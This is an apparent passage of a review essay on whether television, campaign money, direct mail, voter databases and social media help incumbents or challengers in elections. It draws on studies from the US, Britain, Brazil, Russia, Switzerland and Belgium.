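A large lead in news coverage can produce only a small gain in votes. Barari and Rothschild (2021), in *How Republicans and Incumbents Dominate Earned Media in Elections*, counted mentions of candidates on local television news from 2014 to 2020. The incumbent was mentioned more than the challenger in almost 90% of House races and 86% of Senate races. Appearing in 100 more news broadcasts than an opponent in the last two months added only about one or two points to a candidate's vote margin in a county. The gains were largest for experienced challengers in uncompetitive races, who seldom get much coverage. Many voters already know the incumbent, so they probably learn little from another mention.

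Paid television advertising is an unlikely source of incumbents' advantage in House elections. *Does TV Advertising Explain the Rise of Campaign Spending?*, a draft paper by Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, compares House districts in the early 1970s and early 1990s. Airtime cost about 18 times as much in the most expensive districts as in the cheapest. Where it was expensive, candidates switched to mail, and incumbents' margins were not significantly different from those where it was cheap. This is compatible with Prior's account, because much of the airtime he described was free.

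### Party loyalty and the later decline

Proposed causes of the rise in the incumbency advantage include television, redistricting, more help for constituents from members' offices, and a growing difference between strong and weak challengers. If a challenger's experience matters more to voters, incumbents gain more by scaring off experienced opponents. Prior controlled for challengers' experience and found that in the 1960s an experienced challenger took about 3 points more than an inexperienced one. Television did not significantly change how often experienced challengers ran, except in 1966.

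Jacobson considers weaker party loyalty the primary cause, and television and the other factors secondary. From 1956 to 1980, the share of party supporters who voted for their own party's House candidate fell by 16 points. In 1956, about 5% of voters backed one party for president and the other party's incumbent for the House, but from 1972 to 1992 the figure was always above 14%. In his view, members of Congress had more ways to court voters, but these worked only because so many voters had become willing to cross party lines.

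The incumbency advantage also grew for a range of state offices, which fits this explanation. State officials had no access to the studios in Congress, although local stations may have covered them for other reasons.

The later decline is the best evidence for Jacobson's view. By 2012, party loyalty in House elections had returned to its 1956 level of 90%, and only 6% of voters crossed over to the other party's House incumbent. By 2014, incumbency was worth just 3.0 to 3.7 points. Of the 29 Democrats who captured Republican-leaning districts in 1974, more than 80% were still in the House after the 1978 election. In 2008, 17 Democrats captured Republican-leaning districts. Sixteen ran again in 2010, and all lost.

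Jacobson argues that members still have the tools they used in the 1960s, so the tools alone cannot explain the advantage. This argument is convincing for staff, travel and money, but less so for local television. As Prior recounts, the FCC never revoked a license for too little public affairs programming, so stations felt free to cut it. They could replace it with cheap syndicated entertainment, and their newscasts turned to crime, car chases and celebrities. From the late 1970s, cable gave viewers something else to watch during the news. According to PoliSciData's summary of Tucker's *House Members on the News*, incumbents today get little attention outside the campaign season and only a marginal coverage advantage in competitive races.

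Local television may also have weakened party loyalty. Moskowitz found that people in fully in-state markets were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to split their votes between parties for president and senator, and 4 to 5 points more likely to do so for president and governor. These differences are large, since only 8% to 9% of voters split their tickets in these ways. People in the two kinds of market knew equally much about national politics, which suggests that local news, rather than a general interest in politics, made the difference. Voters who know something about their senator have a reason other than party to vote for or against that senator. If local news does have this effect, losing it would strengthen party-line voting and weaken incumbents in districts that lean toward the other party. Moskowitz studied only two recent elections, so he could not say how much of the long-term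 trend this explains.

The rise and fall of the incumbency advantage also affected the contest between the parties. In 1972 and again in 1974, 78 Democratic incumbents won districts that leaned Republican in presidential voting. Such victories helped the Democrats keep the House through the 1970s and 1980s while they lost five of six presidential elections. In 2014, only five incumbents from either party won districts that leaned toward the other party. To the extent that television strengthened individual House members, it also protected the Democratic majority, often against the president's party.

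### Paid advertising

Harry Truman traveled more than 30,000 miles and shook over half a million hands in the 1948 presidential campaign. Four years later Dwight Eisenhower, whose party did not hold the presidency, reached a far larger audience through television advertisements, and won. In the 2012 campaign, presidential candidates and their supporters broadcast more than 1.1 million advertisements.

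Measuring the effect of television advertising is difficult because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighboring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets. Campaigns buy advertising for a whole market, and the counties on its edge contain only about 5% of its population, so they have little influence on the decision. Residents of two similar rural counties can therefore see very different numbers of advertisements for reasons unrelated to local politics.

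Spenkuch and Toniatti combined records of each advertisement broadcast during the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections with data on how many people watched. When the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between their vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point toward the candidate who advertised more. Overall turnout hardly changed. The implied persuasion rate was between 0.01% and 1.1%, far below the 11.6% for Fox News. A few dozen 30-second advertisements give viewers much less exposure than a channel available all year, and viewers know that a candidate paid for the advertisements.

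The arrival of television itself had a larger effect, though on turnout rather than party choice. Television reached some cities more than ten years before others, and Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used this gap to estimate that television reduced turnout in congressional elections by about two percentage points per decade, with a persuasion rate of 4.4%. He attributed the decline to people consuming less news once they had television.

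Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments and also found that advertising had small effects, regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. The effects fade quickly. Eleven months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned the timing of an advertising campaign across 18 media markets. Voters' opinions shifted noticeably, but the change had almost vanished within one to two weeks.

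Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied advertising in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. In the abstract reproduced by Election Law Blog, they report that advertising had much larger effects in the lower races than in presidential ones. Voters usually know less about candidates for state treasurer than about candidates for president, so they can learn more from each advertisement in a treasurer's race.

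Sides and colleagues concluded that advertisements work mainly by persuading people, whereas Spenkuch and Toniatti attributed much of the effect to changes in which party's supporters turned out. The fact that advertising effects differ between offices favors persuasion. If an advertisement brings a Democrat to the polls, that person can vote for every Democrat on the ballot, so the effect should be similar in every race. Both could still be right about different elections, because Spenkuch and Toniatti studied only presidential races, in which most voters have firm opinions and turnout may be easier to change.

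Little-known candidates for minor offices have the most to gain from television advertising. But the effect fades within weeks, so a candidate who can afford only one early burst of advertisements will gain few votes from it on election day. Television advertising therefore favors candidates who can keep paying for it until the end of the campaign, whether they are incumbents or challengers.

### Independent television and allotted airtime

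In the United States, candidates of both major parties could buy airtime from many private stations. In Russia, NTV was the only national channel the government did not control during the 1999 parliamentary campaign. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) reported that the vote for anti-Putin parties was 6.3 percentage points higher where people could receive NTV. That difference is more than ten times the shift that Spenkuch and Toniatti associated with 22 additional presidential advertisements.

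Part of the difference comes from what voters could otherwise watch. Americans who missed a candidate's advertisements still heard about the candidate on the news, while Russians without NTV had no independent national channel. Breaking a government's exclusive control of television can apparently help challengers much more than adding messages to a medium that is already open.

NTV did not help the opposition for long. Putin won the presidency in March 2000, and in 2001 Gazprom, a gas company whose largest shareholder was the Russian state, took over the channel. Because the opposition had depended on a single broadcaster, the regime could remove that support by changing the channel's owner.

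Governments can also regulate airtime without taking over stations. Brazil bars candidates from buying television advertising and gives them free airtime. In the first round of an election for governor, candidates whose coalitions have more seats in the national legislature receive more time, but in a runoff the two remaining candidates receive equal time. Da Silveira and De Mello (2011) used this change between rounds to estimate how airtime affects votes. Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2017) studied the effects of a 2007 reform in Mexico that banned the purchase of political advertising on television and radio and had the electoral authority allot it instead. Spenkuch and Toniatti list both studies among those that found large electoral effects of advertising in newer democracies. One reason may be that voters there are less attached to parties, which leaves more of them open to persuasion.

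Under such systems, the formula for dividing airtime strongly affects who gains. Mexico's reform divided 30% of the slots equally among the parties and 70% according to their votes in the previous election. Suppose seven parties compete, and the largest won 40% of the last vote and the smallest 5%. The largest would get about 32% of the airtime and the smallest about 8%, so the largest party would have eight times the votes of the smallest but about four times the airtime. Brazil's first-round rule gives very little time to an outsider whose coalition has few seats, but an outsider who reaches the runoff is legally entitled to as much television time as the sitting governor.

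## Campaign money, direct mail and voter databases from the 1970s to 2012

Candidates must pay for most persuasion technologies, so who gains from a new one depends partly on who has money and how much each extra dollar helps. US House incumbents have far more money than their challengers. In 2020 the average incumbent raised over $2.7 million and the average challenger a little over $400,000, according to *Money's Not Enough* (2022), a report by the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes restrictions on political spending.

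### What an extra dollar achieves

Usable records of spending on congressional campaigns begin in 1972. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), Jacobson analyzed the House and Senate races of 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending affected the result much more than incumbents' spending did. Surveys suggested that this was because voters recognized the incumbent before the campaign began, while the challenger had to buy that recognition.

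The effect of spending is hard to measure because a candidate's expected vote also affects how much is raised and spent. In the raw data, the House incumbents who spent the most did worst. Jacobson (1990), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections*, explained that incumbents spend heavily when a strong opponent threatens them, so in a simple regression the damage done by the opponent looks like an effect of the incumbent's spending. The same regression overstates the effect of challengers' spending, because donors give to challengers who already look likely to do well.

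In 1988, Green and Krasno tried to correct for this by using an incumbent's spending in the previous election as an instrument. They concluded that a dollar was worth about as much to incumbents as to challengers. Jacobson replied that this held in only one of the five elections he checked, that of 1978. Green and Krasno's estimate also implied that an incumbent close to defeat could reach a safe 60% of the vote by spending about $180,000, but two-thirds of the incumbents who lost between 1978 and 1986 had spent more than that.

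Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, looked only at elections in which the same two candidates faced each other again in the same district. The candidates' talent and the district's leaning stay much the same between such elections, so comparing them removes both factors. Levitt found that spending had extremely small effects for both incumbents and challengers, and his estimates for challengers were about a tenth the size of earlier ones. Rematches are an unusual sample, though. If challengers gain from spending mainly by becoming better known, those who ran two years earlier already have part of that benefit.

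The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Milyo (2013), in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, compared Levitt's results with those of two other leading studies. In all three, equal amounts of money are about equally productive for both sides, but returns diminish steeply. The models use the logarithm of spending, which means that

gain from one extra dollar = β / amount already spent

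where β is the same for both candidates. At the average amounts raised in 2020, an extra dollar would be worth almost seven times as much to the challenger as to the incumbent. Challengers would then gain more per dollar because they have spent so little, and not because their advertisements work better.

The gains are still small. Milyo calculated that an extra $1 million in the closest House races of 2012 would have added between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to a candidate's vote. Yet candidates with very little money almost never win. Of more than 5,000 House challengers between 1972 and 2006, only one who spent less than $100,000 won, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009). This is partly because donors avoid candidates who seem certain to lose, so weak candidates raise less money. Challengers can also win without matching the incumbent's spending. In close House races in 2008,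 Democrats who beat an incumbent spent a median of $1.99 million, while the Republican incumbents who lost spent a median of $2.27 million, according to FEC figures.

### Spending limits in Britain and Brazil

Evidence from Britain and Brazil suggests that caps on campaign spending hurt incumbents. Jacobson had warned that caps would protect them, as they should if challengers get more from each dollar.

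Britain has capped spending by parliamentary candidates since the 1880s. The limit depends on the number of voters and on whether the seat is a county (usually rural) or a borough (usually urban). Several reforms cut the county limits more than the borough ones. Fouirnaies (2021), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, used these differences to study more than 70,000 candidates from 1885 to 2019. Higher limits reduced the number of candidates and increased incumbents' advantages. They mainly hurt Labour, whose candidates increased their spending less than their rivals did when limits rose.

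An earlier version, Fouirnaies's *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (2016, revised 2018), associates a limit £100,000 higher with an incumbency advantage about 2 points larger. The average limit was only £38,000 in 2018 prices, and a more typical difference between seats, about £39,000, would correspond to 0.8 points. This estimate does not rely on the reforms alone, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about the number of candidates. Members of Parliament justified the reforms by pointing to better rural transport, which could itself have changed elections, but the main results held when Fouirnaies allowed counties and boroughs to follow separate trends.

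Brazil introduced spending caps for mayoral elections in 2015, after a corruption scandal. A municipality's limit was R$100,000 or 70% of the highest amount any candidate there had spent in 2012, whichever was greater. The law then adjusted the fixed and percentage-based limits for inflation at different rates, so towns where the 70% figure was just below R$100,000 had a limit of about R$108,000, while nearly identical towns where it was just above had one of about R$134,000.

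*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) compared these towns. The stricter limit brought in 9% more candidates, who were on average 40% less wealthy, and lowered mayors' re-election rate by 11 percentage points. The published version (Avis and colleagues, 2022) also found lower re-election rates and more candidates, but no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

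Jacobson's premise held in Brazil even though his prediction failed. Avis and colleagues estimated that an additional vote cost the average challenger R$22 and the average mayor R$27. Mayors paid more because they raised money easily and had already bought the cheaper votes, so they were also more likely to hit the cap. The cap also attracted candidates who would not otherwise have run. In the model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, halving a limit of R$100,000 reduced the mayor's vote share by 6 points, but by only 3 if no new candidates could enter. The other 3 points reflect the deterrence of potential candidates, which Gelman and King described.

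A spending cap could still protect incumbents if it were lower than what an unknown candidate must spend to become known. This risk is greater in the United States, where candidates buy television time, than in Britain, which bans political advertising on broadcast media, or Brazil, which gives candidates free airtime. British limits also seem to constrain fewer candidates than they once did. CEPR, a network of economists, reports that candidates spent an average of 75% of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, and about a third of it in recent elections.

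A new medium can change the value of campaign money even if candidates cannot advertise on it. For *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (2025), Cagé and Dewitte collected British candidates' accounts from 1857 to 2017. The average candidate's spending fell from 27 years of a household's earnings in the 1860s and 1870s to about two months' earnings in the latest elections, but the correlation between spending and votes grew stronger, peaking in the last quarter of the twentieth century. A freeze on licenses for independent local radio between 1976 and 1980 meant that some places got a station years before others. Votes followed spending more closely in places that had a station, and also where broadband spread fastest between 2005 and 2010. Cagé and Dewitte's explanation is that local media cover the most active campaigns, so money spent on leaflets and meetings also brings free publicity.

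### Why losing parties experiment

Money does not fully explain who adopts a tool first. In *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), the political scientist David Karpf argues that the party out of power has more reason to innovate. Winners trust the methods and consultants they won with, while the losing side's activists and donors want to try something else.

In *Prototype Politics* (2016), the political communication scholar Daniel Kreiss treats defeat as one of several conditions for innovation. A campaign also needs money, time, a willingness to hire people from outside politics, and infrastructure left by earlier campaigns, such as voter files, email lists and specialist firms. Karpf's argument implies that a well-funded incumbent's campaign will be complacent, while Kreiss's implies that it may be the best equipped to build something new.

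Conservative direct mail fits Karpf's argument. Richard Viguerie started his mailing business in 1965, soon after the Republican Barry Goldwater lost the presidential election in a landslide. He began with the names of about 12,500 Goldwater donors, copied by hand from public records. The names were valuable because letters to strangers usually lose money. For example, if a letter costs 50 cents to send and the average gift is $25, a 1% response rate from strangers brings in 25 cents per letter, while a 10% response rate from past donors brings in $2.50. A new group has to lose money for years before its own list becomes profitable, unless it can rent another group's list.

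In 1974, federal law limited individual donations to $1,000 per candidate in each election, which made these lists more valuable. Viguerie raised money for conservative groups that distrusted both Republican leaders and Democrats, and for George Wallace, the segregationist Democrat. He kept rights to many of the names his clients' mailings produced, so each client made him more powerful. On the left, George McGovern, an outsider with little support among Democratic leaders, financed much of his 1972 presidential campaign through direct mail.

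Groups that raised money by mail could attack incumbents directly. In 1980 the National Conservative Political Action Committee campaigned against six Democratic senators, and four of them lost. Ronald Reagan won the presidency by a wide margin on the same day, so it is hard to say how much the mail contributed to their defeats.

The Republican Party itself benefited most from direct mail. In 1981 and 1982, when it held the White House, its committees raised more than five times as much as the Democratic ones. By 1987 and 1988, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Democrats could copy the letters at once but needed years to build comparable mailing lists.

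### From George W. Bush to Barack Obama

National voter databases are harder for Karpf's argument to explain, because the governing party took the lead. After George W. Bush narrowly won the presidency in 2000 while losing the popular vote, the Republican National Committee tested ways to raise turnout and built a database called Voter Vault. The close result apparently motivated the party as much as a defeat would have. Bush's 2004 re-election campaign combined voter records with consumer data to decide whom to contact. The Democrats had a comparable shared database by about 2007.

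Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, ran as an outsider for the 2004 Democratic nomination. He raised more in 2003 than any other Democratic candidate, much of it in small online donations, but withdrew in February 2004 without having won a state. His lead in online fundraising among Democrats lasted only months before John Kerry, the eventual nominee, overtook him. Republicans took much longer to catch up, and had no shared platform for small donations as successful as the Democrats' until 2019.

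Dean's campaign had more influence after it ended. Former staff members founded Blue State Digital, a technology firm. Dean became chairman of the Democratic National Committee in 2005 and oversaw the creation of its shared voter database. Barack Obama used both the firm and the database in 2008. He was a sitting senator, but in the primaries he was challenging Hillary Clinton, who had more support from established party figures. This sequence supports Kreiss's account. An outsider's failed campaign supplied the tools, the defeated party paid to develop them, and a better-funded candidate used them to win.

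In 2012 Obama was the incumbent, and his campaign was more advanced than Mitt Romney's. It had records of its 2008 supporters, no serious primary opponent and more than a year to build its systems. Its analysts scored individual voters on how likely they were to support Obama and to turn out, and also used the data to choose television slots. Romney's party had the stronger motive to innovate because it had lost the previous election, but he spent the spring fighting for the nomination. Orca, his system for tracking turnout, broke down on election day.

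In their 2013 review of the defeat, the Republicans called for heavy investment in data, as Karpf would expect, but they were slow to catch up. Bankston (2023), in *Campaign Strategy in an Age of Information Abundance*, examined millions of spending records from US House campaigns between 2006 and 2018. Democrats shared one database and used it in similar ways, while Republicans had not settled on a single platform. The Republicans still won the presidency in 2016, which suggests that the Democrats' lead in data mattered less than was commonly believed.

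### What the databases could predict

In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh argues that campaigns know much less about individuals than people assume. Their most useful information comes from public records, which list who voted in past elections and, in many states, which party each voter registered with. Some southern states also record race. Consumer data, such as magazine subscriptions, add little. Where voters register by party, a campaign can identify most of its likely supporters. Elsewhere it has to guess from age, neighborhood and similar clues. Databases are worst at identifying persuadable voters, because no public record shows who is open to changing their mind.

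State legislators decide what these records contain and who may use them, so office-holders as a group control much of the voter data available to campaigns. They do not necessarily use that control to favor themselves over challengers, since both can get a public voter file.

Access to a voter file costs little compared with using it well. Bankston found that most House campaigns could not afford highly personalized outreach, even with detailed records and statistical models. One of his cases is Randy Bryce, an ironworker who ran as a Democrat for a U.S. House seat in Wisconsin in 2018. Bryce paid thousands of dollars a month for the party's database and had spent over $100,000 on polls by the primary. By then, his Republican opponent, Bryan Steil, had spent $1,800 on data and nothing on polls. Wisconsin does not register voters by party, so the party loyalties in Bryce's database were estimates.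 Steil won the Republican-leaning district by more than 10 points.

### What campaign contact achieves

Knowing whom to contact is useful only if contact works. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered 40 existing field experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters and left a comparison group alone. They added nine experiments of their own. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or home visits.

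In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. That amounts to one vote for every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic estimate is one vote for every 175. The nine new experiments, which used long doorstep conversations, had an average effect of zero.

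Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels and to how much voters have already heard by then. Earlier contact seemed to work better, with an effect of about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day, much like that of early television advertising.

Voters are easier to move when the ballot gives them no party label to follow. The average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measures and 4.5 in primaries, though the primary figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven estimates and its margin of error includes zero. The lack of a party label may also help explain an older result. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, summarizes five of Alan Gerber's tests of campaign mail as showing that mail worked for challengers and hardly at all for incumbents. In Kalla and Broockman's list, four of Gerber's tests took place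 near general elections and showed no clear effect. The only clear gain, 1.4 points, came in a primary.

There are exceptions in general elections. In one experiment, a candidate went door to door and gained about 21 points among the voters reached, though the margin of error extended from almost zero to 41 points. Any local challenger with enough time can do this without a database, but a candidate for president or governor could meet only a small fraction of the electorate.

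Another exception favors large organizations. Working America, the canvassing group behind the nine new experiments, ran trials early in the 2016 campaign to learn which voters responded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, targeting voters based on these trials gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. The method worked only in some elections, and few campaigns could afford trials on that scale.

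These experiments measured persuasion but not fundraising or getting supporters to vote, which are two of the main uses of a database. Both depend on knowing who already agrees with a candidate, which is what the records predict best. In a general election, this knowledge helps a party that is out of power but has millions of known supporters far more than a new party with none.

Outsiders have a better opportunity in primaries, where campaign contact seems to persuade voters and where Dean and Obama both raised large sums from small donors. But the party owns the voter database, and its leaders may side with the incumbent. In 2016 Tim Canova challenged Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a House member who also chaired the Democratic National Committee, in a Florida Democratic primary. The state party at first refused him its voter file under a policy of denying it to anyone challenging a sitting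 Democrat. It gave him access after public criticism, and he lost the primary.

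## Websites, social media and online advertising from 1996 to 2024

In the mid-1990s, many observers expected the web to help small parties and unknown candidates because a candidate could open a website without a party's approval, even if the party refused to share its voter file.

### Publishing and being read

Margolis and Resnick disagreed. Their book *Politics as Usual* (2000) predicted normalization, partly because of cost. A basic site was cheap, but skeptics pointed out that a professional one was expensive to maintain and that large parties could hire specialists to run it (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning*, 2022). The evidence was mixed. In 2003 the political scientist Pippa Norris compared party websites in 15 European Union countries and found no important difference in how much large and small parties' sites offered.

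The web made publishing almost free, but getting noticed was still difficult. In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2008), Matthew Hindman found that a small number of political sites received most of the links and visits. Search engines ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, so popular sites were easier to find and gained still more visitors and links. Blog readership was similarly concentrated, and the most widely read bloggers were mostly highly educated professionals.

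The number of websites or accounts reveals little about votes because it does not show who sees them, and many visitors to a party's site already support the party. Candidates who adopt a tool early also differ from those who do not. For example, an energetic candidate may both open an account and knock on more doors, so in a simple comparison, votes won by canvassing would appear to come from the account. If both candidates in a race adopt the tool, its effects may cancel out, however persuasive it is.

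In *When the Nerds Go Marching In* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Gibson explained the conflicting results as stages of a cycle. Challengers try a new tool first because they have less to lose, which produces equalization. Professionals then refine the tool, its price rises and richer candidates take over. In her account, the cycle ran once with websites and email and began again with social media. The mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because a researcher can always explain equalization or normalization by placing the country in an experimental or a professional phase.

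### Who uses social media, and who gains

One American result conflicts with the order of Gibson's cycle. Gainous, Segal and Wagner (2018), in *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?*, compared the social media reach of US congressional candidates with their election results. In 2012, candidates who spent more on their campaigns also gained more from social media, but by 2016 lower spenders gained more. Gainous and colleagues suggest that conventional campaigning drew attention to candidates' accounts in 2012, while by 2016 social media was popular enough to work without that help. Unlike most studies of adoption, theirs connects reach to votes, but it cannot fully separate cause from effect, since candidates may gain followers because they are already popular.

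Fischer and Gilardi applied their distinction between absolute and relative equalization to all 91 national votes held in Switzerland from 2010 to 2020. They collected posts from the four weeks before each vote on 473 Facebook pages of parties, unions and other organizations. The government's side published more posts (10,211 against 8,047), but it also had more organizations posting, an average of 46 per campaign against 27. The typical challenger organization posted about a third more than the typical one on the government's side. Challengers' posts also drew more likes, comments and shares, an average of 64 per post against 39.

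Facebook posts were more balanced between the two sides than newspaper advertisements, particularly from 2014 on. A quarter-page advertisement in the tabloid *Blick* cost 11,300 Swiss francs, while a Facebook post required only staff time. The difference was clearest for popular initiatives, in which citizens put a proposal on the ballot by petition. The government's side placed more newspaper advertisements in 71% of these votes but published more Facebook posts in only 59%. Facebook did not help challengers in optional referendums, in which they try to block a law. The government's side placed more newspaper advertisements in half of those votes and published more Facebook posts in 57%.

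Comparing free posts with paid advertisements probably makes Facebook look more equal than it is, since organizations can also pay Facebook to promote their messages. Fischer and Gilardi could not include this spending because Swiss groups did not have to disclose it. Attention online also does not guarantee victory. In 2020, challengers far outperformed the government's side on Facebook, probably because of intense campaigns for two initiatives, one on corporate responsibility and one on immigration. Both failed, although the corporate responsibility initiative won a narrow majority of the popular vote.

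Belgium has better records of paid campaigning. It let candidates buy online advertisements for the first time in the 2019 federal election, while keeping its ban on television and radio commercials. Vanden Eynde and colleagues examined the legally required accounts of 1,798 candidates, of whom 1,425 had spent something. Incumbents, meaning members of parliament or of the government, spent an average of €25,618 on their whole campaigns, and challengers spent €3,789. The accounts showed spending on digital tools by 89% of incumbents and 76% of challengers. Among these candidates, incumbents spent an average of 13% of their budgets on digital tools and challengers spent 16%. These averages imply that a typical incumbent spent roughly €3,300 online and a typical challenger about €600.

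Vanden Eynde and colleagues nevertheless report strong support for equalization, because they compare candidates with similar total spending, spending caps and other characteristics. Among such candidates, an incumbent's odds of spending anything online were 59% lower than a challenger's, and the incumbents who did spend online devoted a share of their budget that was about 4 percentage points smaller. Challengers gave digital tools a higher priority, but few had an incumbent's budget, partly because Belgian law allows candidates at the top of a party's list to spend far more than those lower down, and incumbents hold many of the top places.

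*Does Digital Campaigning Make a Difference for Individual Candidates* covers 1,253 serious contenders in the federal, regional and European elections that Belgium held on the same day in 2019. Digital spending had no effect on how well they did, whereas spending on traditional tools did. This casts doubt on the claim Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made in defense of political advertising on his platform, that a ban would favor incumbents. Vanden Eynde and colleagues concluded that the claim seemed to hold in Belgium, but challengers there may have put a larger share of their money into the less effective digital tools.

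Online campaigning in Belgium soon became expensive, as Gibson's cycle predicts. Belga's *Political parties spent 15m euros on digital advertising in 2024* reports that the total was the highest since monitoring began in 2020. Yet the biggest spender was Vlaams Belang, a far-right party that had never been in the national government. A campaign tool can become too expensive for poor outsiders and still be useful to a well-funded party outside government.

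### Twitter and donations to newcomers

The best evidence that social media helps newcomers comes from campaign donations. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) studied 1,834 politicians who ran for the US Congress and opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014. They focused on donations below $1,000, because larger donors may have other motives, such as lobbying.

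Comparing donations before and after a candidate joined would not be enough. A candidate might open an account in the same week as a fundraising drive, and the drive would raise donations everywhere. An effect of Twitter, however, should be larger where more people use Twitter. Petrova and colleagues therefore compared the change in states with high and low Twitter use, which they measured by Twitter's share of the web pages that a panel of internet users visited. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is

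D = β₁T + β₂(T × P) + γ + ε

D is the logarithm of a candidate's donations in a given week. T is 1 once the candidate has joined Twitter and 0 before, and P is Twitter use in the candidate's state that year. γ is a separate baseline for each candidate in each month, so the equation compares weeks within the same month of the same campaign. ε is the variation left unexplained. The coefficient of interest, β₂, measures how much larger the rise in donations after joining Twitter was in states where Twitter was popular.

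Petrova and colleagues compared states at the 75th and 25th percentiles of Twitter use. In the month a candidate joined Twitter, weekly donations rose 2.9% more in the high-use state at 2009 levels of Twitter use, and 22.8% more at 2014 levels. For candidates who had never been elected to Congress, the differences were 4.7% and 41.4%. Experienced politicians had no significant gain.

These large weekly percentages are modest in dollars because the average candidate was raising only $1,534 a week in small donations when joining. At 2014 levels, a candidate would raise an extra $2,565 over the whole campaign if the effect ended after eight weeks, and $7,728 if it lasted until the election. The average newcomer running for the House raised about $250,000 in total, so the gain would be between 1% and 3.1%. Petrova and colleagues calculated this range by dividing the dollar gain for all candidates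 by newcomers' smaller totals, so it omits the larger weekly effect they found for newcomers.

All these figures are differences between states with high and low Twitter use. No state had zero Twitter use, so the study could not reliably estimate the full effect of opening an account. The comparison would also be misleading if candidates in high-use states increased their other campaigning in the week they joined. Petrova and colleagues checked 12 categories of campaign spending, television advertising and news coverage, and found no such increase in any.

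The extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before. At 2014 levels, donations to newcomers from new donors rose 44.8% more in the high-use states, while donations from repeat donors did not rise significantly. Candidates who were already on Facebook gained nothing from joining Twitter. House candidates gained but Senate candidates, who are usually better known, did not, and most of the money came from within the candidate's own state. The most likely explanation is that potential supporters learned from Twitter that a candidate existed. In Jacobson's account, challengers must buy this recognition, which incumbents already have.

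The study provides much less evidence about winning. At the upper end of Milyo's estimate for close House races, $7,728 would raise a candidate's vote share by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if a dollar had ten times the effect for a candidate who had spent little, the gain would stay below 0.1 points. The donations may matter more as a sign of wider effects that the study did not measure. People who learn of a candidate on Twitter and send money may also vote, volunteer or tell their friends, and many others may learn of the candidate without donating.

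Newcomers are also a different group from challengers. Some newcomers ran for open seats, which had no incumbent, and a defeated member of Congress trying to return would count as experienced.

Later evidence fits Hindman's argument about concentrated attention. *The Returns to Viral Media* (Böken, Draca and colleagues, 2025) compared daily small donations to members of Congress in 2019 and 2020 with the likes their tweets received. Donations were higher on average when tweets got more likes, but the gains were so uneven that they resembled a winner-takes-all market. This suggests that the average gain from joining Twitter is a poor guide to what most politicians can expect. Because everyone in the sample already held office, the study does not show whether outsiders could have won the same attention.

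A large online following can occasionally make up for a huge disadvantage in money. According to the Washington Examiner's *Can followers become voters?*, Angie Nixon, a Florida state representative, raised less than $1 million for the 2026 Democratic Senate primary and spent just $50,000 on digital advertising. Her opponent, the retired army officer Alexander Vindman, had $16 million. Nixon had hundreds of thousands of followers and won. But this was a primary, where outsiders have their best chance, and an unknown number of other candidates with large followings lost.

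### Facebook and television advertising

Television advertising is wasteful in a small district. If a television market contains 20 state house districts of equal population, a candidate in one of them pays to reach viewers in all 20, although only one viewer in 20 can vote for that candidate. Facebook lets the candidate pay to reach only that district and start with a small budget.

*Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) used Facebook's public archive of political ads to study the 2018 elections, from Congress down to state legislatures. Many more candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly in races for lower offices. Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help challengers and other candidates with few resources.

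Candidates who used both media began their Facebook advertising earlier in the campaign and made it more partisan, less negative and less focused on issues. Partisan messages are better suited to raising money and rousing supporters than to winning over opponents. If the Facebook advertisements were mainly meant for this, Facebook would have been most useful to candidates who already had supporters, including candidates from a large party out of power.

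Rich campaigns bought most online advertising, even though it was cheap. The Trump and Biden campaigns and their allied groups spent an estimated $435 million on digital advertisements in 2020, about a quarter of their advertising budgets, according to *Digital Advertising in the 2022 Midterms*. At one point in that year's Democratic primaries, the leading candidates were spending more on Facebook than on television, as Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) note. Campaigns also still used television. Fowler, Franz and Ridout report in *The Blue Wave* that a record number of television advertisements aired in the 2018 midterms. Online advertising let poorer candidates advertise and gave richer ones an additional medium. The 2018 comparison covers who advertised and what they said, so it cannot show whether the poorer candidates gained votes.

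### Twitter and presidential elections

Twitter seems to have moved some of its users away from Donald Trump, even though he was the best-known politician on the platform and his 2016 digital director, Brad Parscale, credited Twitter and Facebook with his victory. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) estimated that a 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. The persuasion rates were 8.6% in 2016 and 9.4% in 2020, between those for NTV and Fox News.

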